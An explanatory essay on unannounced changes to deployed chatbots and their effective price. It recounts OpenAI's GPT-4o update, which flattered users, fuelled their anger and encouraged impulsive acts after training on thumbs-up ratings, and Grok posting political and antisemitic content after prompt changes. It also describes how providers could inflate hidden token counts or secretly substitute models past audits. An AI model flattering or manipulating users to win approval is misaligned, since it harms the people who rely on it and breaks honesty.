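OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that went to all ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains a chatbot partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes that included better use of memory, newer data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

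An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer, and each of three new changes adds 1.2 points to it. If each change is tested separately, flattery still loses 1.8 points, so the model learns to avoid it and the tests reveal no problem. When all three changes are combined, flattery gains 0.6 points and the model learns to flatter.

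OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI had no launch test for. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test than to the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

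OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. But OpenAI had just started using thumbs-up ratings as a training reward, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned to earn them. Pandora's short tests underestimated how much listeners would come to dislike extra ads. OpenAI's test seems to have misjudged the direction of users' reaction as well as its size, perhaps because people enjoy flattery in a single answer but tire of it over many.

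By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began returning everyone to the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that one default personality couldn't suit all 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. OpenAI doesn't say in either account how much more often the model flattered people.

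In a release note on April 25, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive, but it couldn't warn users about flattery it hadn't recognized. It did not publicize the update further because it expected the effect to be small. OpenAI later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

OpenAI kept that promise in August 2025, when it announced a slightly warmer GPT-5 and reported that its tests showed no increase in flattery. It seems to have broken the promise in January 2026, when it cut thinking time.

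### How the goblins multiplied

The GPT-4o update combined several changes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how small effects can also build up from one model to the next. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked it to count those words too. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175 percent more often than before the launch. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI took no action.

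The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. The cause was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as others, on average. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language that happened to favor answers with creatures in them. Some of those answers then became training examples for later models, which learned to mention goblins even when nobody had asked for a nerdy style.

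OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. In the release note, it cited simpler options and better responses as its reasons and did not mention goblins. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed at once that the model often brought up goblins, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against them to Codex, its programming tool.

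Here the small steps added up to something people noticed, and the memorable word "goblin" made it easier to notice. If each model had instead become slightly worse at chemistry, users would have had no such word to look out for. The goblins also saved OpenAI nothing, so they are evidence that gradual change can go unchecked for months, but not that anyone profits from it.

### Faults that users saw before the tests did

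In August 2025, users began to complain about Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults.

- From August 5, the routing software sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8 percent of requests at first. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour.
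- From August 25, a badly configured server occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Opus 4.1 had this problem until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- New software released at about the same time exposed a hidden bug in a shortcut for finding the likeliest next tokens. The shortcut sometimes missed the best token altogether.

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes the company as saying the routing fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was true for most of the month, but about 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in the same exchange tended to go there too, so some people had a much worse experience than average.

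This helps to explain how users could notice a fault that Anthropic's evaluations had missed. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally failed 20 percent of tasks and failed 40 percent on the wrong servers. With 0.8 percent of requests going astray, the overall failure rate would rise to only 20.16 percent. By the formula given earlier for fixed tests, a developer would need about 980,000 questions before and after the change to detect that reliably. Someone stuck on the wrong server would need about 80. (These failure rates are invented. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage further.)

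At least some of the Reddit users who kept complaining after Anthropic marked the Opus 4.1 problem as fixed may have been right, because both of the other faults were still affecting some Claude models in early September. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company fixed the main faults by September 12 and published its full explanation on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

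To fix the third fault, Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency. In the retail theory, an improvement like this loses money if customers don't notice it. But Anthropic made this one after weeks of public complaints, when customers were paying unusually close attention.

OpenAI's investigation of Codex that autumn found no single large fault. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports for the Codex team that complaints had increased around the launch of a new model in September. The team assigned some of its best engineers to look for causes full time for a week, and they found several small ones:

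- Some older hardware performed slightly worse than the rest.
- In long conversations, Codex replaces the text with a summary to save space. People were relying on this more, and each summary made the answers less accurate.
- When the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which was risky if something interrupted it.
- A bug occasionally made the model change languages in mid-sentence. It affected less than 0.25 percent of sessions.

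The team ruled out its recent prompt changes as a cause, and found that two stray line breaks in each request made no difference. It also found that people were connecting Codex to more outside tools, which can make it less reliable, so part of the apparent decline may have come from users' setups.

The finding about hardware matters most for the retail comparison. The engineers built statistical models to predict, hour by hour, whether people kept using Codex, based on details such as the model version, the time of day and the hardware. The results gave some support to the idea that people were less likely to continue on the older machines. Users couldn't see which machine was answering, so if the pattern is real, they were responding to a small difference in quality that they had no way to identify, much as Google's users did with delayed search results. The team removed the old hardware,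 but its evidence is thin because it hadn't assigned users to machines at random and didn't publish the size of the effect.

Accidents might produce more lasting cuts than lasting improvements. A developer watches its computing bill closely, so it should soon notice a bug that makes the model think too long, whereas one that makes it think too little saves money and can last for weeks, as the mistaken cut to Extended did. But the Claude Code deletion bug probably increased computing and still lasted 15 days, so watching the bill isn't a very reliable way to catch even the bugs that raise it.

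### Grok's prompts

xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on X, where anyone can see it misbehave. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. The company began publishing Grok's prompts, and promised safeguards so that employees couldn't change them without a review, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports.

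xAI didn't say who had done it. For an earlier prompt change, in February, there is only an xAI engineer's word that a single employee was responsible, according to Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed a July 7 update that it said had accidentally restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One instruction described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", KEYT reports. xAI's explanation may be incomplete, because the company had also just updated Grok's published prompt to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

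Publishing a prompt lets readers see revisions to it, but not whether other software is adding instructions. The Grok cases have little to do with the retail theory, because neither change saved xAI money and both were obvious.

### What discovery cost

None of the developers says in these accounts how many subscribers it lost. The Codex team says its main product measures showed no immediate sign of trouble while complaints were growing. The retail theory would predict this, but broad measures could easily hide a small rise in cancellations, particularly when Codex was gaining users so quickly.

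The developers did incur other costs. OpenAI set up a permanent team to monitor how well Codex performs in real use. On April 23, 2026, Anthropic reset the usage limits of every Claude Code subscriber, which gave people who were close to their limits some extra computing. In the earlier subscription example, serving the average subscriber costs $12 a month, and a revision saves 60 cents a month. Claude Code's lower default lasted 34 days, and over that time the developer in the example would save about 67 cents per subscriber. If a reset led the average subscriber to use an extra quarter of a week's computing, the reset would cost about 69 cents per subscriber and cancel the saving.

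That only matters for revisions that come to light, and these accounts can't show how many never did. Suppose a drastic revision has a 50 percent chance of leading to a published account and a small one has a 1 percent chance. Four accounts of drastic revisions and one of a small revision would point to about 8 drastic revisions and 100 small ones. Developers also don't write post-mortems about improvements that nobody noticed, so the accounts can't show whether small cuts outnumber small gains.

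### Denials and how to test them

In both of its reports, Anthropic denied lowering quality on purpose. In 2025 it said that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In 2026 it said, "We never intentionally degrade our models". The 2026 report also describes how Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, knowing that the results would be slightly less intelligent. The 2026 denial is consistent with this change if "models" means the weights and not the settings, but that distinction would probably matter little to a subscriber who got worse code in March.

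The 2025 denial is easier to test because it refers to specific conditions. A tester could ask Claude the same kinds of questions at the busiest and quietest hours for a month. If Claude normally gets 80 percent right, about 215 questions a day in each period would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-point difference. The tester should use an ordinary subscription as well as the API, because the Claude Code changes never reached the API. They should also record how long each answer takes. A difference could still come from an unintended fault that appears only under heavy load, as one of the 2025 faults might have.

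Testing a claim about a developer's intentions requires the developer's own records. An independent auditor could check, for every revision from the past year, including those nobody complained about, what the developer's tests showed before launch, how much computing the revision saved and whether the developer told users. If the retail logic applies, the unannounced revisions should include many that saved money and that the developer knew before launch would make answers slightly worse.

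## Prices, contracts and law: is a model change really unpriced?

Chatbot subscribers want useful answers, so if a revision gives them fewer for the same fee, each useful answer costs them more. The comparison with groceries may therefore still hold, even though the retail argument is about shoppers who overlook a changed price on a shelf label and the chatbot's listed price stays the same.

Suppose an API customer discards any answer that isn't good enough and asks again. Leaving out the cost of the prompt, each useful answer then costs an average of

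$$p = \frac{r\,(v + h)}{s}$$

where $r$ is the price per token, $v$ is the number of tokens in the visible answer, $h$ is the number of reasoning tokens that the provider bills for but doesn't show, and $s$ is the share of answers that are useful. In this invented example, the listed price is $10 per million tokens, and an answer starts with 500 visible tokens and 1,500 hidden ones.

| Revision | Cost of one answer | Share useful | Cost of a useful answer |
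| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.00 cents | 80% | 2.50 cents |
| 10% more hidden reasoning | 2.15 cents | 80% | 2.69 cents |
| Slightly weaker answers | 2.00 cents | 78% | 2.56 cents |
| Both | 2.15 cents | 78% | 2.76 cents |

The two revisions together raise the effective price by 10 percent. The extra tokens would appear on the customer's bill, but the drop in quality wouldn't appear anywhere.

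### The same fee for a different amount

For subscribers, the effective price depends mainly on usage limits. On August 29, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would permanently raise Claude Code's standard weekly limits by 25 percent from September 14, the same day a temporary 50 percent boost would end. The AI Downside's *Claude Code’s ‘25% Bigger’ Weekly Limits Are a 17% Cut* (2026) calculates that if the old standard limit was 100, subscribers went from 150 to 125. For someone paying $20 a month, as in the earlier example, the effect depends on how much they use.

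| Units wanted per week | Cost per unit at a limit of 150 | Cost per unit at a limit of 125 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.6 cents | 4.6 cents | None |
| 140 | 3.3 cents | 3.7 cents | +12% |
| 150 or more | 3.1 cents | 3.7 cents | +20% |

Compared with the limit before the boost began in May, the heaviest users now pay 20 percent less per unit. Anthropic gave both percentages in the same thread, so the change was announced. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) reports that the post about the increase drew 5.4 million views and a correction from other users, and argues that a promotion lasting four months becomes the product. Someone who subscribed in June had never known a lower limit. A 20 percent price rise is also well above the range, up to about 5 percent, in which rises outnumbered cuts at Dominick's, so the retail theory predicts that people would react.

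OpenAI gave its customers less information in November 2026, when it emailed Codex users to say that its meter had undercounted usage for some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. After the correction, they reached their limits sooner for the same fee. Gupta (2026) points out in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the email contained no figures. Subscribers knew that the effective price had risen but had to work out by how much from their own usage.

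Routing can have a similar effect. Since March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who exceed their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking have got answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, according to OpenAI's release notes. Codex was more open about this in November 2025. When users reached 90 percent of their five-hour limit, it let them choose whether to accept weaker answers from a smaller model in return for up to four times the usage.

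Lowering the default effort, as in Claude Code and GPT-5.2, can raise or lower the effective price. Suppose it cuts tokens per answer by 30 percent and reduces the share of useful answers from 80 to 76 percent. A subscriber who always reaches the weekly limit gets 36 percent more useful answers for the same fee, while one who never reaches it gets 5 percent fewer.

The number of tokens per task can also fall. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as more token-efficient than its predecessor and charged the same rates, which amounts to an unlisted price cut. Software between the customer and the model can raise the number of tokens. In the QuantiBias study, an overnight update added about 520 tokens to each request, which would have raised the bill of anyone paying by the token.

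### What a dishonest provider could gain

A provider that bills by the token has a reason to overstate the count. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note that the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge twice as much for the same word.

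If customers care only about the text and can't see how the model generated it, a provider can bill them for tokens the model never produced. Those tokens are pure profit if computing costs depend on the tokens the model really produces. Competition can increase the temptation. If an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, a dishonest one can advertise $8, report 25 percent more tokens and earn the same from each answer. It attracts more customers because it looks 20 percent cheaper.

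Publishing the probability of every token would make cheating harder, because customers could challenge an implausible division of the text into tokens. Many providers restrict a model at each step to the most likely tokens, whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Finding the division with the most tokens that this rule allows is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. But a dishonest provider can cheat without finding it. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a program that splits a few tokens and reports the new division only if it is plausible.

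On 600 prompts, this raised the bill for a small Llama model by up to 11.2 percent when the allowed tokens covered 99 percent of the probability, and by 0.28 percent when they covered 90 percent. It worked at temperatures above 1, which people use more for creative writing than for business software. The experiment shows what a provider could do and isn't evidence that any company does it.

A proposed remedy is to charge by the character. At four characters per token, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters, and dividing a word into tokens differently no longer changes the bill. The provider's margin would vary, since some texts need more tokens per character than others. Charging by the character also doesn't work for hidden reasoning, because customers can't count its characters. OpenAI's documentation says that reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens", and Google's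 pricing includes them too, as *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways to inflate hidden reasoning. A provider can report a false count or pad the reasoning with pointless text. Padding takes some computing, but the extra text would be there if the provider had to show the reasoning to a customer.

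Auditing hidden tokens is difficult because much of the evidence comes from the provider. *Token Inflation* (2026) examines two proposed auditing methods, CoIn and PALACE. CoIn failed to detect a provider that inflated its token counts by an average of 1,469 percent by reusing or making up plausible blocks of reasoning. At that rate, 1,000 real tokens would appear on the bill as about 15,700. PALACE predicts how many reasoning tokens an answer should have needed, but a provider could raise those predictions by rewriting its answers or supplying misleading training data.

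### Paying for one model and getting another

A provider can also save money by switching to a cheaper model without telling customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that compressed models scored nearly the same as the originals on several standard benchmarks, so an auditor who can pay for only a few runs would struggle to tell them apart. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can blame a low score on that setting. The similar scores also suggest that customers may lose little from the substitution, at least on tasks like those in the benchmarks.

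This is what economists call moral hazard, where one side of a contract can act in ways the other can't see. The usual remedy is to pay for results. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) warns that quality checks are noisy, so a provider might use an expensive model, get a poor mark by bad luck and decide the expense isn't worthwhile. The paper proposes a contract that lets the customer look at a cheap signal first, such as the length of the answer, and then decide whether to pay for a proper check.

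In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the provider secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens, and each extra token improves accuracy less than the one before. Suppose accuracy after $t$ tokens is $0.9\,(1 - e^{-t/1000})$ and tokens cost $6 per million to produce. If the customer pays 5 cents per correct answer, the provider earns most by stopping at about 2,000 tokens, where accuracy is 78 percent. At 10 cents, it would stop at about 2,700 tokens, where accuracy is 84 percent. Under a flat subscription, the provider earns nothing extra for a correct answer, so only the risk of losing the subscriber discourages it from stopping sooner.

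The main analysis assumes that checking an answer costs nothing, and its tests use questions with known answers. Checking a contract summary means reading the contract, which may cost more than the summary did.

### Saving money without lowering quality

Developers also have an honest way to cut costs. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI of the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five benchmarks. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

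The rate at which prices fall varies with the task and over time. They fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. They fell 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

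In the earlier subscription example, shorter answers reduced serving cost by 5 percent. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a developer could get the same saving by waiting about a week. At 4.7-fold a year, the wait would be 12 days.

Falling costs also reduce what a developer saves by cutting quality. If serving a subscriber costs $12 a month today and 92 cents a year from now, shortening answers by 5 percent will save less than 5 cents instead of 60. The cut would then be profitable only if monthly cancellations stayed below 4.01 percent, compared with 4.3 percent today. But a developer that spends its savings on better models and longer reasoning may still be paying $12 per subscriber, and would have as much reason to shorten answers as before.

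Prices may also have fallen faster than costs. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it. In a comment on their article, a reader, Nils Lehr, said that investors may be subsidizing users.

Falling costs weaken the motive for deliberately lowering quality, but they give developers more reasons to revise their models, because a developer has to change something to get the savings. A model that is cheaper to run may still write differently or fail on different questions, even with the same benchmark score.

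### What developers promise about versions

The main developers all offer both aliases and snapshots, but they name them differently.

| Developer | A name that can move | A name for one version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | `gpt-5` | `gpt-5-2025-08-07` |
| Anthropic | `sonnet`, in Claude Code | `claude-sonnet-4-6` |
| Google | `gemini-flash-latest` | `gemini-3.5-flash` |
| xAI | `grok-4.7` | The model's name followed by a date |

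At xAI, a plain model name generally points to the latest stable version, whereas the plain name of a newer Anthropic model points to a fixed snapshot. A programmer who switches from one company's models to the other's could easily misread the names.

Customers often learn that an alias has moved only when it happens. According to a copy of Google's changelog on Tech Dev Notes (2026), Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, and announced in the same entry that `gemini-flash-latest` now pointed to it. xAI's *Release Notes* say that users of `grok-voice-latest` moved automatically to Grok Voice 3.0 on October 14, at the same price. Anthropic advises companies that run Claude Code through another company's cloud to pin their versions, because a new release can otherwise "break silently" for users whose accounts don't yet have access to it.

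On its deprecation page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and at least three months for specialized variants and image models. Previews may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. GPT-5 got the full six months. But on October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on January 14, 2027. That was only three months' notice, and OpenAI gives no reason for it on the page. One of them is the snapshot that Facchini used in tests a year apart.

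Six months' notice that a model will be withdrawn gives a business time to test a replacement, but it doesn't cover changes in the behavior of a model still in use. Anthropic tells customers that if a pinned Claude model starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an update to the company's infrastructure. That is candid, but it doesn't tell them what changed or when.

Changelogs don't reliably fill this gap. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it was rolling back a version of o4-mini deployed less than a week earlier, after its monitoring detected more responses that raised content flags. That version was meant to improve the length of responses, but the notes have no entry for its deployment. If the revision had gone well, readers of the notes might never have learned of it.

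*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine developers on 29 questions about such practices. The average score was 44 percent of the available points, with a range from 22 percent for Meta to 63 percent for Cohere. Eight of the nine keep a public changelog, but most of these changelogs cover new models and prices much better than changes in the behavior of existing models. Only two developers publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. DeepSeek used the name `deepseek-chat` for ten documented releases over 19 months. None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses. One person did the scoring, though a second checked the evidence.

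Contracts can also discourage outsiders from testing models for changes. Cohere forbids using its service for benchmarking. Five other developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, restrict using their models to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these restrictions could plausibly cover benchmarking too. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports. An academic who tests Claude is in a different position from a direct competitor, but uncertainty about how Anthropic would interpret the clause might still deter them.

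### Matching a safety evaluation to the model in use

A developer's safety report describes a model as it was when it was tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, from the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examined whether outsiders can tell if a report still applies, using the public documents of seven developers and six hosting companies. To pass, a company's documents had to identify the exact version it evaluated, let API users see which version was answering, and explain which changes would lead to a new evaluation. None of the 13 companies met all three requirements.

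The audit also ran four small tests, or probes, of systems in use:

- One looked at safety responses in which the model redirects the user instead of refusing.
- One compared different endpoints serving DeepSeek V3.
- One compared different languages within a single deployment.
- One repeated the same prompts for 30 days, with random variation switched off as far as possible.

Behavior varied in all of these respects, but only the 30-day probe tests for change over time. A difference between languages, for example, could have existed since the model's release. The audit notes that it can't identify the cause of the variation, because the companies don't publicly link the system in use to the one they evaluated.

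Better records are technically possible. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the hosting company Replicate gives each version a content hash, a code computed from its files, and keeps old versions available. A tester who saves the hash can later confirm that the files haven't changed. Together AI publishes how heavily it compresses each model, while six other hosts don't.

### What counts as a big enough change in law

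Four sets of rules show how differently lawmakers have drawn the line.

| Rule | Applies to | What triggers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Directive 2019/770, Article 19 | Consumers' digital services | A right to leave if a change does more than minor harm to access or use |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of intended purpose |
| California's SB 53 | The largest AI models | A new or "substantially modified" model |
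| French order of April 2024 | Packaged goods in large food stores | Any cut in quantity that raises the price per unit |

The EU directive comes closest to the case of a chatbot subscriber. It lets a company change a digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company clearly informs the consumer. If the change harms their access or use, consumers can cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the harm is minor or the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost.

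The exception for minor harm limits the right to leave but not the duty to inform, which applies however small the change is. A developer that makes a small cut to save money could therefore break the rule by not announcing it. The developer might reply that the change was maintenance, or that its contract describes a service that constantly changes. The right to leave is worth little to monthly subscribers, who can cancel anyway and would save a month's fee at most. Businesses that buy through an API generally have to rely on their contracts, because the directive protects consumers.

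Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, has to assess the system again after a "substantial modification". Slightly shorter or less accurate answers from an ordinary chatbot wouldn't normally meet that test. Under the European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, an outside company takes on a provider's duties if it modifies a model using more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Abraham and Bucknall object that a test based on computing misses many changes to deployed systems. A new system prompt, for instance, requires no training.

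SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and is mainly about catastrophic risks. A developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, but the law sets no numerical test for "substantially". An unannounced cut in thinking time would probably not qualify as a substantial modification.

The French order, the simplest, has required large food stores since July 2024 to post a notice for two months beside any product that has shrunk, giving the old and new quantities and the rise in the price per unit. The order doesn't cover software, but a similar notice for Claude Code could have shown that the weekly limit had fallen from 150 to 125, a 20 percent rise in the price per unit. OpenAI's email about Codex gave no figures, so it would not have met that standard.

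### Can many small steps stay below the line?

Suppose a developer makes the five cuts in the earlier testing example, each lowering accuracy by two percentage points. Each might count as minor under the EU directive, and Article 19 has no rule for a series. The subscriber has a better argument under other articles, which require the service to match the contract and consumers' reasonable expectations throughout the subscription. A subscriber could therefore complain about the whole ten-point decline without identifying any single cut. If a fault appears in that time, the company has to prove that the service was as promised. For a paid service, it also has to prove that a fault is too minor to justify cancellation.

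That helps only someone who has noticed a fault, and there is no agreed standard for how accurate a consumer can reasonably expect a chatbot to be. Small changes may therefore escape the directive in practice, even where it covers them.

A threshold applied to each modification separately is easier to avoid. Ten rounds of retraining that each use 5 percent of the original training compute add up to half of it, but no single round comes near a one-third threshold. Under SB 53, later training counts toward the $10^{26}$-operation threshold that determines whether the law covers a model, but the law doesn't specify whether several small changes can together count as a substantial modification. The French order has no minimum, so if a manufacturer takes ten grams out of a package three times, each reduction requires a notice.

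Such a rule is harder to write for AI, because answers aren't labeled with their quality the way packages are labeled with their weight. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation, and a measurable drift in behavior would require new documentation. Any change to certain parts, such as the system prompt, routing or reasoning budget, would go into a public log, however small its effect. A developer could stay below the first two thresholds by changing its model gradually, unless regulators compared each version with a fixed baseline. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that a developer could also tune its model to the official tests.

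The log would be harder to evade, but a developer that adjusts its prompts every week would add 52 entries a year, and most subscribers would sensibly ignore them. Outside testers would have more reason to read them. With a dated entry for every change, Vasilyev could have checked whether Anthropic had changed anything on the days when Opus 5 became more neutral.
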